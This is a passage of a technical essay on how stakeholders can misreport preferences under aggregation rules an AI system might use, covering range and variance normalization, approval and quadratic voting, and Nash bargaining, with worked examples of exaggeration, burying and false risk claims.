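S1 controls only the second sum, and each score enters it separately and linearly. Raising an option's score helps S1 if $u_x - \bar u$ is positive and hurts if it is negative. S1's best report therefore gives 1 to every option it likes better than its own average and 0 to every option it likes less. Because this report uses only two scores, range voting, in which people score options and the highest total wins, turns into approval voting, in which people mark the options they accept.

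S1's average is 0.53 and B is just above it, so S1 reports (1, 1, 0). S2's average is 0.57, which gives (0, 1, 1), and S3's is 0.6, which gives (1, 1, 0). The totals are 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C, so the best policy still wins even though everyone has exaggerated. S1 also gains very little from exaggerating here. The second sum is 0.533 for the exaggerated report and 0.507 for the honest one, so S1 would lose about 5% of the influence available by reporting honestly.

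These three reports are not stable if people can see one another's. S1 notices that A is the only serious rival to B and drops B to 0. A and B then tie on 2, and a coin toss between them is worth 0.8 to S1, compared with 0.6 for B. S2 cannot usefully respond, because S2 already gives B the maximum and A the minimum. But S3, who slightly prefers B to A, drops A to 0, and B wins with 2 against 1 for each of the others. Without S3's response, A and B would have stayed tied. Once S3 has responded, nobody can gain by changing their report alone. S2 would like C to win, for example, but dropping B would produce a three-way tie worth 0.57 to S2, less than the 0.7 that B provides.

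### Large groups and small ones

Nuñez and Laslier (2014), in *Preference intensity representation*, show that the move to extreme scores holds for large elections in general. They use a model in which a voter considers, for each pair of options, the probability $p_{xy}$ that $x$ and $y$ will tie for first place. The expected gain from a report is

$$\sum_{\{x,y\}} p_{xy}\,(r_x - r_y)(u_x - u_y)$$

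This is again linear in the scores. If all ties are equally likely, the formula reduces to the comparison with one's own average. If a tie between A and B is much more likely than any other, S1 should score A at 1 and B at 0, which is the lie that made A win above. So S1 may put B at the top or the bottom with the same preferences, depending on which race looks close.

Because the gain is linear, some extreme report always does at least as well as a nuanced one. S1's honest report (1, 0.6, 0) is a mixture of 60% (1, 1, 0) and 40% (1, 0, 0). Its value is the same mixture of their values, so one of them must be at least as good. Nuñez and Laslier call a report extremal if it isn't a mixture of other reports and doesn't score all options alike. They prove that if two point-adding rules have the same extremal reports, up to a change of unit, they have equivalent equilibria in large elections,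 with the same likely winners. A scale from 0 to 100 is therefore equivalent to approval voting in such elections. Their result also covers the popular rule that gives each person a fixed number of points to divide among the options. In a large election, this is equivalent to letting each person name a single option, because the extremal reports put all the points on one option.

As Nuñez and Laslier recount, Dhillon and Mertens had themselves expected voters to use only 0 and 1, "except possibly with very small sets of voters". The exception is real. The linear formula assumes that one person's report can't noticeably change how likely the various ties are, and in a committee it can. Nuñez and Laslier construct an election with seven voters who give each of three options, X, Y and Z, a score of 0, 1 or 2. One voter values X at 0, Y at 6 and Z at 1, and gives Y the full 2 points and X none.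 Given how the others vote, X finishes with 6 points and Y with 4, 5 or 6, each equally likely. Z has 5 points before this voter scores it:

| Points for Z | Result | Average value to the voter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | X wins, or ties with Y | 1.00 |
| 1 | X and Z tie, sometimes with Y as well | 1.11 |
| 2 | Z wins outright | 1.00 |

One point brings Z level with X and preserves the chance of getting Y. A second point would destroy that chance, so the middle score is the voter's only best choice. A designer therefore can't predict what form lies will take in a small group without knowing what its members expect of each other. Members can still lie, as S1's first lie shows. *Overstating* adds that offering more grades doesn't much change which options can win in small electorates.

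### Dividing goods

When an AI system divides something among its users, such as computing time, the options are amounts instead of separate policies, and the equilibria are different. *Manipulation of preferences and relative utilitarianism* (Sobel, 2001) studies people who divide several goods by reporting utility functions to a relative utilitarian rule. Reports must be increasing and concave, meaning that each further unit of a good adds no more utility than the one before. The paper compares the results with a market in which everyone has the same budget, nobody can ask for more of a good than exists, and prices adjust until demand equals supply. Any division that this market could produce from people's true utilities is also an equilibrium outcome of the reporting game. Under further conditions, the game has no other equilibrium outcomes unless people randomize their reports.

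Suppose two people divide a single good. One person's utility equals the fraction $x$ they receive, and the other's is $\sqrt{x}$. With honest reports, the rule gives the first person three quarters and the second one quarter, for a total utility of 0.75 + 0.5 = 1.25. But the second person can claim that half of the good is practically as valuable as all of it, so their reported utility rises at a rate of 2 up to the halfway point. To get more than half, the first person would have to report a rate of at least 2 beyond the halfway point, and no concave function that goes from 0 to 1 can be that steep there. If both people make the same claim, they split the good equally, as two buyers with equal budgets would, and their total true utility is 0.5 + 0.71 = 1.21.

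In this case manipulation reduces the total by about 3% and leads to a division that many people would call fair. Nobody in an equal-budget market prefers another person's share, since they could have bought it themselves. But the rule no longer responds to how much people really want things. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, had already shown that equal-budget market outcomes are equilibria for two people under a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's. In problems of this kind, adding normalized utilities and multiplying gains may give the same results once people report strategically.

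### Changing the list of options

People can also shift a 0-to-1 scale without lying, by changing which policies are on the list. Suppose somebody adds a policy D that S1 places as far below C as A is above C. D would be at −1 on S1's old scale, so after rescaling, S1's utilities are 1 for A, 0.8 for B, 0.5 for C and 0 for D. The gap between A and B has halved, from 0.4 to 0.2, so S1 now has half as much say in the contest between them, even though S1's feelings about both are unchanged.

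S2 can exploit this to get C, the policy with the lowest total. S2 proposes a D that would be a disaster for S1 and S3, at −9 on their old scales, and no worse than A for S2. If all three then report honestly, the scores are:

| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C | Policy D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.9 | 0 |
| S2 | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| S3 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Total | 1.98 | 2.66 | 2.8 | 0 |

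C wins because D, which has no chance of winning itself, makes S1 and S3 seem almost indifferent among the other three options. S1 and S3 could defend themselves by exaggerating. If S1 alone scored C at 0, B would win again, so the trick works best against people who score honestly.

Relative utilitarianism can't avoid this problem entirely. Dhillon and Mertens argue that if strength of preference is inferred only from people's choices, it has to come from comparing options with one another, so the other options can't be irrelevant. The invariance axiom limits the problem, since a new option changes a person's scale only if it is worse than their current worst option or better than their current best.

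*Normalized Range Voting Broadly Resists Control* (Menton, 2018) shows that it is NP-hard under this rule for an organizer to work out which options to add or delete to make a chosen one win, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case. This is weak protection when the list is short. An organizer with ten spare options has only 1,024 combinations to try, and S2 needed only one. Under range voting without normalization, adding options can never make an existing option win, because the old scores don't change. A designer who wants both normalization and this protection could fix the reference points before anyone proposes a policy, for example by having each person rate everything against the same two agreed outcomes. But people would then have a reason to misstate how they feel about those two outcomes.

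A related problem arises when there are too many options for anyone to rate them all. In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) describe voters who agree that four options are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2. Half of them rate the first three options and half rate the last three. If the system rescales each person's ratings separately to run from 0 to 1, the first half give the third option a 1, since it is the best they rated, and the second half give the second option a 0, since it is the worst they rated. The averages are 0, 0.17, 0.83 and 1, whereas rescaling the full set of shared ratings would give 0, 0.25, 0.75 and 1. Allouah and colleagues prove that no reasonable method that rescales each person in isolation can always recover preferences that everyone shares. Such rescaling also lets a person who can choose what to rate choose their own scale. Their algorithm, Mehestan,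 instead uses the options that voters have rated in common to align the scales, and limits how far any one voter can move an option's score. The limit reduces what an exaggerator can achieve, but people still have a reason to exaggerate up to it.

### Spotting exaggeration

Exaggerated reports put most scores at the ends of the scale. Every normalized report contains a 0 and a 1, so only the scores for the remaining options can reveal exaggeration. If most of those are also 0 or 1, people may be exaggerating, but they may also see the options as simply good or bad, or not want to bother choosing a number in between. Nuñez and Laslier cite field studies in which voters said they liked giving finer opinions, so a complete absence of middle scores would be suspicious. A stronger sign is a score that changes with the options' chances of winning. If people like S1 give B a 1 when all three policies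 seem to have a chance, and a 0 when A and B are nearly tied, their tastes can't explain the difference.

### Is approval voting good enough?

There is a good case that none of this matters much, because approval voting is a decent rule. Approvals still carry some information about strength of preference. For example, under the average strategy, S1 approves B at 0.6 but would not at 0.4. In models of large electorates where voters act on imperfect information about the standings, strategic approval voting elects the option that would beat every other head to head, if there is one. In the running example, that option is B. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, also make a case for approval voting in large elections with three candidates.

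Exaggeration does badly when a narrow majority cares little and a large minority cares a lot. Suppose 51 people value A at 1, B at 0.45 and C at 0, while 49 value B at 1 and the other two at 0. With honest scores, B totals about 72 and A totals 51. But the 51 value the three options at 0.48 on average, so when everyone exaggerates they approve only A, and A wins by 51 to 49. This lowers welfare by 29% from what was attainable and defeats the purpose of collecting utilities, which was to let strong preferences outweigh weak ones.

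Results are worse when only some people exaggerate. Suppose 60 people have utilities (1, 0.6, 0) and 40 have (0.6, 1, 0). A has the higher total utility, 84 to 76. If the 40 report (0, 1, 0) and the 60 stay honest, B wins by 76 to 60. Each exaggerator shifts the difference between the totals for A and B by 1 point, while each honest person shifts it by only 0.4, so an exaggerator counts two and a half times as much. If the 60 also exaggerated, A would win again, by 60 to 40.

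For a large group, then, a designer who expects some people to exaggerate should probably offer approval ballots instead of a fine scale. Strategic voters wouldn't have used the intermediate scores anyway, while honest voters would have lost influence by using them. Approval ballots do lose the extra information that honest people would have supplied, which is worth keeping if nearly everyone is honest.

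People still have to choose a threshold for approval. *Utilitarian Approval Voting* proposes that the system collect ratings and convert them into approvals using a threshold it computes. This spares people the calculation, but they can still misreport their ratings. If the threshold is each person's average rating, S1 can withdraw approval from B by rating it 0.4 instead of 0.6, and A and B are tied again.

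## Choosing a scale: variance normalization and shared beliefs

Under range normalization, people can gain influence by exaggerating because they can move a middle score to 0 or 1 without penalty. If the system instead gives everyone's scores the same variance, moving scores to the ends widens their spread, and the system shrinks all of them to compensate. S1 gained about 5% in influence under range normalization by reporting (1, 1, 0) instead of (1, 0.6, 0), but loses about 8% with the same exaggeration under variance normalization. Some writers on AI alignment therefore describe variance normalization as strategyproof if everyone has the same beliefs about the outcome, but this is true only under a narrow reading of "the same beliefs", and S1 can still make A win by misreporting.

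### The case for equal variance

The main argument for variance normalization is based on fairness rather than honesty. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* starts from the principle of equal say, which holds that a scale should give each party the same influence over decisions, whatever that party wants. The paper applies the principle mostly to moral theories. Critics can object that nobody can be unfair to a theory, but this objection doesn't apply when the parties are people.

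To make "say" precise, the paper compares each utility function with one that gives every option the same value. A person with such a flat function has no effect on the decision, so distance from flatness can serve as a measure of influence. With $n$ options, we can treat a utility function as a point in $n$-dimensional space. The flat functions form a line through that space, and the nearest point on the line is the one where every option has the person's average utility $\mu$. The ordinary straight-line distance to it is

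$$\sqrt{\sum_x (u_x - \mu)^2} = \sqrt{n}\,\sigma$$

Giving everyone the same distance therefore means giving everyone the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and so the same variance.

Other ways of measuring distance lead to other scales. If distance is the largest deviation, equal say means equal range. If it is the sum of absolute deviations, equal say means an equal average distance from the median option. The paper prefers straight-line distance because it treats all directions in the space alike, but concedes that this choice isn't obviously right.

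Its other argument uses voting power, which is the chance that a vote decides the result when nothing is known about the other votes. If we add one person's utilities, with a very small weight, to a total we know nothing about, they can reverse the order of two options only if the options were almost tied. The chance of a reversal is proportional to the gap between the person's utilities for the two options. If we count only this chance, equal say means equalizing the average gap between pairs of options. But a reversal also matters more to the person when the gap is large. Multiplying the chance of a reversal by its value to the person gives a quantity proportional to the square of the gap. The average squared gap is proportional to the variance, so equal say then means equalizing the variance.

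| What the scale makes equal | Argument that leads to it |
|---|---|
| Range | Distance, measured by the largest deviation |
| Average distance from the median | Distance, measured by the sum of deviations |
| Average gap between two options | Voting power, counting only the chance of being decisive |
| Variance | Straight-line distance; voting power, counting what the change is worth |

Variance is the only entry that both arguments support. But the voting-power proof needs strong assumptions of ignorance. Before any reports arrive, every option must be equally likely to lead, and the presence of one option on the list must give no information about which others are on it.

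The paper also rejects two simpler scales. The economist Amartya Sen suggested equalizing the distance from the worst option to the average, and the philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested equalizing the distance from the average to the best. In the paper's example, one person finds nearly everything good and a few options terrible, and another has exactly the opposite tastes. Each scale gives one of them much more influence than the other, even though their preferences are mirror images.

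Range normalization treats those two alike but has trouble with a different pair. Suppose there are 100 policies. One person rates half of them 1 and the other half 0. Another rates one policy 1, one policy 0, and the remaining 98 close to 0.5. In a choice between two of those 98, the first person's preference often counts at full strength, while the second person's has almost no effect. Equalizing variance multiplies the gaps between the second person's ratings by about seven relative to the first person's. This looks fairer for choices among the 98, but it also makes the second person's ratings of the two extreme policies count about seven times as much. A designer has to decide whether someone who is nearly indifferent between most policies should have that much influence over the few choices they care about.

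### One decision or many

Each of these scales can be applied within one decision or across every decision the system may face. Rescaling within each decision can produce cycles, whichever statistic is used. With only two options, each person's utility function has a single gap, and any statistical method makes that gap the same size for everyone, so the result is a majority vote. Suppose three people rank the options, from best to worst, as C, B, A; A, C, B; and B, A, C. Then two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer A to C, and two prefer C to B.

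A vote between A and B alone has the same defect in the running example. S3's gap of 0.2 counts as much as S2's gap of 0.7, because the vote leaves out the third policy, which would have shown the difference. Scaling across decisions restores the difference, but people then have to report on many more options. They can also misreport in a new way, by understating how much they care about decisions they expect to win anyway and saving their influence for close ones.

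### When honesty is the best report

The argument for honest reporting uses the influence model from the previous section, in which raising an option's score slightly raises its chance of winning. With equal weights on the options, the part of S1's expected utility that depends on the report $r$ is proportional to

$$\sum_x r_x(u_x - \bar u) = n\,\mathrm{Cov}(r,u)$$

The covariance is large when the report is high where S1's true utility is high and low where it is low. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations:

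$$\mathrm{Cov}(r,u) \ \le\ \sigma_r\,\sigma_u$$

The system fixes $\sigma_r$ at 1, and $\sigma_u$ depends only on S1's true preferences, so S1 can't do better than $\sigma_u$. S1 reaches this limit only if $r_x - \bar r = k(u_x - \bar u)$ for some positive $k$, so the report must match the true utility function except for its arbitrary zero and unit.

Owen Cotton-Barratt had argued for this scale in *Geometric reasons for normalising variance to aggregate preferences* (2013), which includes a theorem that agents voting under a fixed variance do best by submitting their own utility functions. The theorem again uses the setting of a priori voting power, where a voter knows nothing about how the others will vote.

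The same reasoning covers less extreme ignorance. In Nuñez and Laslier's model of large elections, the gain from a report depends on the probability $p_{xy}$ that options $x$ and $y$ will tie for first place. Suppose that the system computes each variance with weights $\pi_x$ on the options, and that the tie probabilities follow the same weights, so that $p_{xy} = c\,\pi_x\pi_y$ for some constant $c$. The gain is then

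$$\sum_{\{x,y\}} c\,\pi_x\pi_y\,(r_x - r_y)(u_x - u_y) = c\,\mathrm{Cov}_\pi(r,u)$$

and the inequality applies as before. So honesty is best if three conditions hold. One person's report must have only a small effect on the chances of the various ties. Everyone must have the same beliefs about those ties, up to the constant $c$. And the system must use weights that match the beliefs.

Agreement about which option will probably win doesn't by itself remove the incentive to lie. In the running example, S1 would still gain by lying even if all three stakeholders knew one another's reports and therefore had the same beliefs. Weights that match the tie probabilities may also not exist. With three options, some set of weights fits any positive tie probabilities, but with four options there are six pairs to fit and only four numbers to adjust.

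Even when all the conditions hold, the guarantee is only Bayesian. With three or more options, Gibbard's theorem for ratings rules out full strategyproofness, because variance normalization is deterministic and has no dictator.

### Burying a rival

S1's old lie was to report that B is no better than C. With equal weights on the three policies, this now just fails. It widens the gap between S1's normalized scores for A and B from 0.97 to 2.12, and S1 needs 2.13. S1 can do better by ranking B below C, even though B is truly S1's second choice and C the worst:

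| S1's report for (A, B, C) | Total for A | Total for B | Total for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.6, 0), honest | 0.246 | 1.406 | −1.652 | B |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.525 | 0.537 | −1.062 | B |
| (1, 0, 0.5) | 0.335 | 0.019 | −0.355 | A |

Voting theorists call this burying, which means ranking a strong rival below options one likes even less. Under equal variance, S1 has limited spread. An extreme score for C would waste some of it on a policy that won't win, so S1 moves C to the middle and uses all the spread on the contest between A and B. S1 doesn't have to go that far, since a score of 0.02 for C and 0 for B would already make A win.

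The lie works because S1 knows that the contest is between A and B, and the theorem excludes such knowledge. If S1 thought all three ties equally likely, burying B would lower the covariance between S1's report and true utilities from 0.41 to 0.16, and S1 would give up about 60% of the available influence.

Burying is also more dangerous to the group than exaggeration. Suppose S3, who prefers B to A, expects the same contest and buries A by reporting (0, 1, 0.5), while S1 buries B. S2 reports honestly. S1's and S3's scores cancel exactly, so S2 alone decides, and C wins. C has the lowest total true utility of the three policies, 1.0 against 2.3 for B, and both liars get their worst outcome. S3 could have made B win with the milder lie (0, 1, 0), but only by guessing correctly what S1 would do. Under range normalization, nobody gains by raising a hated option above a tolerable one to make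 the tolerable one lose, because giving both options 0 is just as effective.

The advantage of knowing which contest matters also grows with the number of options. With $n$ equally weighted options, the widest gap that a person can create between two of them is $\sqrt{2n}$, by placing one at the top, the other at the bottom and the rest midway between them. For 100 options, that gap is 14.1. An honest person whose utilities are evenly spread from 0 to 1, and who values the two front-runners at 1 and 0.6, contributes a gap of only 1.4. A well-informed liar therefore counts about ten times as much as that person, compared with two and a half times as much under range normalization.

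Range normalization, or the approval ballots it tends to turn into, is therefore safer when people can see the standings or guess them from experience. Equal variance is more suitable when they can't, for example when an AI system makes many unfamiliar decisions and nobody can predict which options will be close.

### Who sets the weights

Calculating a variance requires a weight for each option. Equal weights give power to whoever writes the list of options, even though they may look neutral. In the previous section, S2 got C chosen under range normalization by proposing a policy D that would be a disaster for S1 and S3. The same proposal works under variance normalization, for the same reason. If all four policies have equal weight and everyone reports honestly, C wins with 2.19 against 1.89 for B.

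The weight on D decides the outcome. If D has a weight of 10% and the other policies share the rest equally, C wins. If D has a weight of 5%, B wins. S2 therefore has a reason to argue that D is a serious possibility, and S1 and S3 have a reason to deny it.

Asking people for the probabilities gives them something else to misreport. Suppose the weights on A, B and C move from a third each to 45%, 45% and 10%. In the contest between A and B, S1's gap grows by 34% and S3's by 51%, but S2's by only 9%. S1 and S3 have extreme opinions of C, which accounted for much of their spread under equal weights. When C's weight falls, more of their normalized spread comes from the gap between A and B.

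Matching the weights to a contest that everyone can foresee also causes problems. If C has no weight, its score doesn't affect anyone's variance, so people can give it any score. S1's honest score for C is −4 and S3's is −9. S2 can score A and B honestly, give C a 20, and make C win with a total of 7. Even if everyone scored C honestly, putting all the weight on A and B would bring back the majority vote between two options, with S3's 0.2 counting as much as S2's 0.7.

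*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proposes taking the weights from the decision-maker's fundamental prior, the probabilities it would assign before learning anything about the world. If the weights came from its current beliefs, the scale would shift every time it made a decision or learned something, and it could choose an option knowing that it would regret the choice once the scale had shifted. When the parties are different people, their priors differ, but the paper argues that any method of combining preferences has to settle on one set of probabilities anyway.

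In an AI system, the designer chooses the weights. The obvious protection is to fix them before anyone proposes options, and to base them on something stakeholders can't easily influence, such as a record of earlier decisions. A newly proposed D would then get little weight unless policies like it had often come up before. Near-copies of a policy should share one weight, so that people can't raise the weight on a type of policy by submitting many versions of it.

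### Quadratic voting with a fixed budget

Voting theorists derived the same constraint from quadratic voting, in which people can cast several votes for an option, but the cost is the square of the number of votes, so two votes cost 4 credits and ten cost 100. Suppose everyone has the same budget and can vote for or against each option. Adding one vote to every option wouldn't change the winner but would usually cost credits, so a sensible voter balances votes for and against until they sum to zero. The total cost, which is the sum of the squared votes, is then $n$ times the variance of the person's votes, where $n$ is the number of options. If everyone spends their full budget, everyone's votes therefore have the same variance.

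*Quadratic voting for the 2018 Review* describes a proposal to use the idea on the online forum LessWrong, where members would choose the best posts of 2018 for a book. Each of about 500 established members would get 500 points to spend on roughly 75 nominated posts. The formula was slightly different from the usual one. The first vote for a post would use 1 point, the second 2, the third 3 and so on, so someone who gave three posts 5, 8 and 1 votes would spend 15 + 36 + 1 = 52 points. Votes against a post would use the same number of points as votes for it.

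A commenter pointed out that, with about 25 places in the book, some posts would be certain to get in. Further votes for them would be wasted, so members would have a reason to move their points to posts near the threshold and rely on others to vote for the favourites. If many people did this, an outstanding post could end up with a low score. The organizers also planned to publish a snapshot of the results halfway through the two-week vote, from which members could have seen where the threshold was.

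In the same discussion, Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting methods, was generally sceptical of quadratic voting. Quinn argued that its mathematics assumes people strategize individually, whereas in practice strategy appears mostly when there are factions, which strategize as groups. Quadratic voting may be more vulnerable to this than other methods, and Quinn thought that each patch for the problem creates two new ones. Quinn was only about 70% confident in each of these points, and on reflection thought the forum was close to an ideal place to try the method, since its members were engaged, respected one another and had few factions. Quinn suggested letting people choose between a quadratic ballot and ordinary scores, then scaling the two kinds so that they had the same average size.

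*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) reports that nobody had yet rigorously studied the fixed-budget form of quadratic voting. It proposes a version for several issues and proves that one can efficiently check whether a given set of votes is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody could gain by changing only their own votes.

### Buying votes

Economists have studied quadratic voting mainly in a version where votes cost money or something else of lasting value. Lalley and Weyl (2018), in *Quadratic Voting*, consider a choice between two options. Let $2u$ be what a voter would give to have one option instead of the other, and $p$ the chance that an additional vote changes the result. A voter who buys $v$ votes gains about $2puv$ and pays $v^2$. Another vote is worth buying as long as the marginal gain, $2pu$, exceeds the marginal cost, $2v$, so the voter stops at

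$$v = pu$$

If everyone has the same $p$, votes are proportional to the strength of people's preferences, and the side with the larger total value wins. In the earlier example of a mild majority, 51 people would gain 0.55 if A beat B, and 49 would gain 1 if B beat A. If these numbers also measure what the voters would pay, the totals are in the ratio 28 to 49, and B wins, as a utilitarian would want.

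Lalley and Weyl prove that only a quadratic price has this property for every possible set of preferences. If $v$ votes cost $v^a$, people buy votes in proportion to $|u|^{1/(a-1)}$. As $a$ approaches 1, people with slightly stronger preferences buy far more votes, and the person who cares most becomes a dictator. As $a$ grows without limit, everyone buys one vote and the majority decides.

The assumption of a common $p$ is the shared-beliefs condition again. Someone who thinks the race is twice as close as others do will buy twice as many votes for the same preference. Even if everyone is rational and knows how values are distributed in the population, $p$ isn't the same for everyone. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2014) analyses a large group in which each person knows only their own value and this distribution. When the two sides are evenly balanced on average,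 people do buy votes almost exactly in proportion to their values.

When one side is favoured, its lead can't be very small, because many opponents would then find it worth buying enough votes to overturn it. The lead can't be very large either, because that side's supporters would see that their votes made no difference and would stop buying. It can therefore settle at a level that deters every opponent except those with almost the strongest feelings possible. If one of these extremists is present, that person buys enough votes to reverse the decision. But the probability that a group of $N$ people contains one is only of the order of $1/N$, so the expected loss of welfare shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

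*Efficiency in Collective Decision-Making via Quadratic Transfers* (Eguia, Immorlica and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to more than two alternatives. For each alternative, a person chooses how strongly to express support or opposition and pays the rest of the group the square of that intensity. As the group grows, the probability that the best alternative wins approaches 1.

Some evidence suggests that these results don't depend on perfect rationality. Lalley and Weyl cite laboratory experiments in which people's votes were roughly proportional to their values, with some noise, and numerical work on smaller groups in which the welfare loss was rarely more than a few percentage points. They still advise against high-stakes political use without further smaller-scale experiments.

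The most common objection is that votes would reflect wealth as well as strength of preference. If a dollar matters a tenth as much to a rich person as to a poor one, the rich person will buy ten times as many votes to express an equally strong preference. *Voting Squared* (Posner and Weyl, 2015) discusses this problem and the widespread taboo against buying votes. Giving everyone the same number of "voice credits" removes the advantage of wealth, but people then need a reason to save their credits. In a single decision between two options, people with no other use for their credits would spend them all, so everyone would have the same number of votes no matter how much they cared. Lalley and Weyl therefore assume a long series of decisions, none of them very important by itself.

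Collusion is harder to deal with. If ten people with the same preference each take the others' gains into account, each will buy ten times as many votes as before, and the group will have the influence of a hundred people acting separately. One person with several accounts can do something similar, since ten votes cost 100 credits from one account but only 10 if ten accounts buy one each. On an AI service where anyone can open an account in a minute, the designer would have to verify identities to keep people from avoiding the rising price of votes this way.

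## Choosing a bargaining rule: risk attitudes and fallback claims

Range and variance normalization both build a common unit from people's reports, and people can gain by manipulating that unit. The Nash bargaining solution needs no common unit because rescaling one party's utilities doesn't change which outcome has the largest product of gains, so a party doesn't benefit from claiming to care more about everything.

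The result still depends on the shape of each party's utility function, which describes its attitude to risk, and on the disagreement point, or fallback. A party can lie about both.

### Dividing a computing budget

Suppose two parties share one unit of computing budget. The first gets $x$, the second gets $1-x$, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. Their utilities are $x^a$ and $(1-x)^b$. A party with an exponent of 1 is risk-neutral, so it values half the budget as much as a coin toss for the whole. A party with an exponent of 0.5 is risk-averse and would accept a quarter of the budget in place of the coin toss, since $\sqrt{0.25} = 0.5$.

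The product of the utilities is largest where its logarithm, $a\ln x + b\ln(1-x)$, is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{a}{x} = \frac{b}{1-x}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad x = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the first party has $a = 0.5$ and the second has $b = 1$, honest reports give the first party a third of the budget. If it claims $a = 1$, it gets half. Its true utility rises from 0.58 to 0.71, while the second party's falls from 0.67 to 0.5.

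It may seem odd that risk aversion matters at all, since the budget is divided without any gamble. The reason lies in the general condition for the Nash outcome. With $u$ and $v$ for the two parties' utilities from their own shares, the condition is

$$\frac{u'(x)}{u(x)} = \frac{v'(1-x)}{v(1-x)}$$

If a party with share $x$ can ask for a little more, $\delta$, at a small risk $p$ that the whole deal collapses, asking is worthwhile when $p$ is less than about $\delta\,u'(x)/u(x)$. The ratio $u'/u$ is therefore the risk of collapse the party would accept per unit of extra budget, and the Nash solution makes this ratio equal for both parties. A more risk-averse party accepts the same risk only at a smaller share, where it has less to lose.

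Giving risk-averse people a smaller share makes sense as a prediction of how haggling ends. Kıbrıs distinguishes using a bargaining rule to predict an outcome from using it to recommend one, as an arbitrator would. An AI system's role is closer to the arbitrator's. An arbitrator has less reason to give people a smaller share because they dislike risk, so a lie that prevents this isn't obviously harmful.

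### Claiming the least risk aversion

Suppose the system accepts only risk-averse or risk-neutral reports, which means that the reported functions must be concave. If a concave function starts at 0, its slope at $x$ can't exceed its average slope up to $x$, so

$$u'(x) \le \frac{u(x)}{x}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \frac{u'(x)}{u(x)} \le \frac{1}{x}$$

A straight line reaches this limit at every point. Claiming to be risk-neutral thus secures the largest possible share, whatever the other party reports. The first party's share under four pairs of reports shows the pattern:

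| First party's report | Second party reports $1-x$ | Second party reports $\sqrt{1-x}$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, established this result for a single good, where both parties claim to be risk-neutral and the rule divides the good equally. Kannai (1977), in *Concavifiability and constructions of concave utility functions*, covered several goods when everyone knows how each party ranks bundles. The dominant strategy is then to report the least concave utility function that fits that ranking.

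The designer can predict these lies without knowing what the parties believe about each other, which is unusual. But the reports then contain no information, so the designer could have divided the budget equally without asking. The party that is truly more risk-averse benefits from the lying, because it would have received less than half the budget if both had reported honestly.

### Claiming to like risk

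Gómez (2003), in *Bargaining and Incentive Compatibility*, asks why a party that is willing to lie would limit itself to risk-averse claims. Suppose the first party honestly reports $\sqrt{x}$ and the second reports $1-\sqrt{x}$, as if it enjoyed risk. The two reported utilities add up to 1 for every division, so their product is largest when each is 0.5, at $x = 0.25$. The second party gets three quarters of the budget, compared with two thirds if it had reported its true, risk-neutral utility.

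The first party gets at least a quarter, because the Nash solution gives each party a reported utility of at least 1/2 on a 0-to-1 scale. On a plot of the feasible pairs of utilities, the Nash outcome is a point $(v, w)$. The tangent at that point to the curve of equal products meets the first party's axis at $2v$. No feasible pair lies beyond this line, and one feasible pair gives the first party 1, so $2v$ is at least 1 and $v$ is at least 1/2.

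When the parties can claim to be risk-loving, no report is best against everything the other party might say. Gómez finds that any division can result in equilibrium if both parties truly prefer it to a coin toss for the entire budget. In this example, the first party can get anything from a quarter to a half. But if the parties claim too much, so that their reports imply that some lottery offers a combination of utilities no fixed division can match, Gómez's rule tosses the coin. Each party then has an expected utility of 0.5, less than the 0.58 and 0.67 they would get from honest reports.

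The order of reporting also matters, because a party that commits before the other can choose the end of the range it prefers. The first party could secure a half if it commits before the second, but the second could hold it to a quarter if the order is reversed. A designer can remove this advantage by collecting sealed reports at the same time.

An AI system that acts as arbitrator can also refuse risk-loving reports, as Gómez accepts. This reduces the range of equilibria to equal division, the best point in that range for the more risk-averse party. The restriction has no clear meaning when the options are separate policies, because there are no amounts over which a utility function could be concave. In the running example, with a disagreement point of 0 for everyone, honest reports lead to B. If S1 reports that B is worth nothing, the Nash solution becomes a lottery with a 47% chance of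 A and 53% of B, which raises S1's true expected utility from 0.6 to 0.79.

### Which risks matter

*Nash bargaining and risk aversion* (Rausser and Simon, 2016) shows that the usual summary of these results, that less risk-averse parties do better, does not always hold. Under the Nash solution, the outcome depends on a party's attitude to gambles that could end in no deal or a very bad one, but not on its attitude to gambles among good deals.

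Suppose a clinic needs 1% of the budget for a job it can't do without and has little use for the rest. Its utility rises linearly from 0 to 0.9 over the first 1%, then linearly to 1 over the remainder. Against a risk-neutral party, the Nash solution gives the clinic exactly 1%. The party with utility $\sqrt{x}$ gets a third, even though it dislikes gambles between larger shares and the clinic is risk-neutral about them. Anyone predicting shares from a questionnaire that offered only such gambles would therefore wrongly expect the clinic to get more than the other party. The clinic could also raise its share of the budget to a half by falsely claiming to be risk-neutral throughout.

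Sometimes a party should exaggerate its risk aversion instead. Roth and Rothblum (1982), in *Risk Aversion and Nash's Solution for Bargaining Games with Risky Outcomes*, consider agreements that are themselves risky and may leave a party worse off than no deal. A party that dreads the bad outcome needs better terms before it will agree. Say that sharing the hardware gives the first party a 10% chance of a data leak, which would leave it 0.9 units worse off than no deal. Otherwise it keeps its share $x$. If it weighs losses $k$ times as heavily as gains, its expected gain is

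$$0.9x - 0.1 \times 0.9k = 0.9(x - 0.1k)$$

If the second party is risk-neutral and bears no risk, the Nash solution gives the first party $x = (1 + 0.1k)/2$, where $k$ is how heavily the first party claims to weigh losses relative to gains. A party that weighs them equally gets 0.55, and one that claims to weigh losses twice as heavily gets 0.6.

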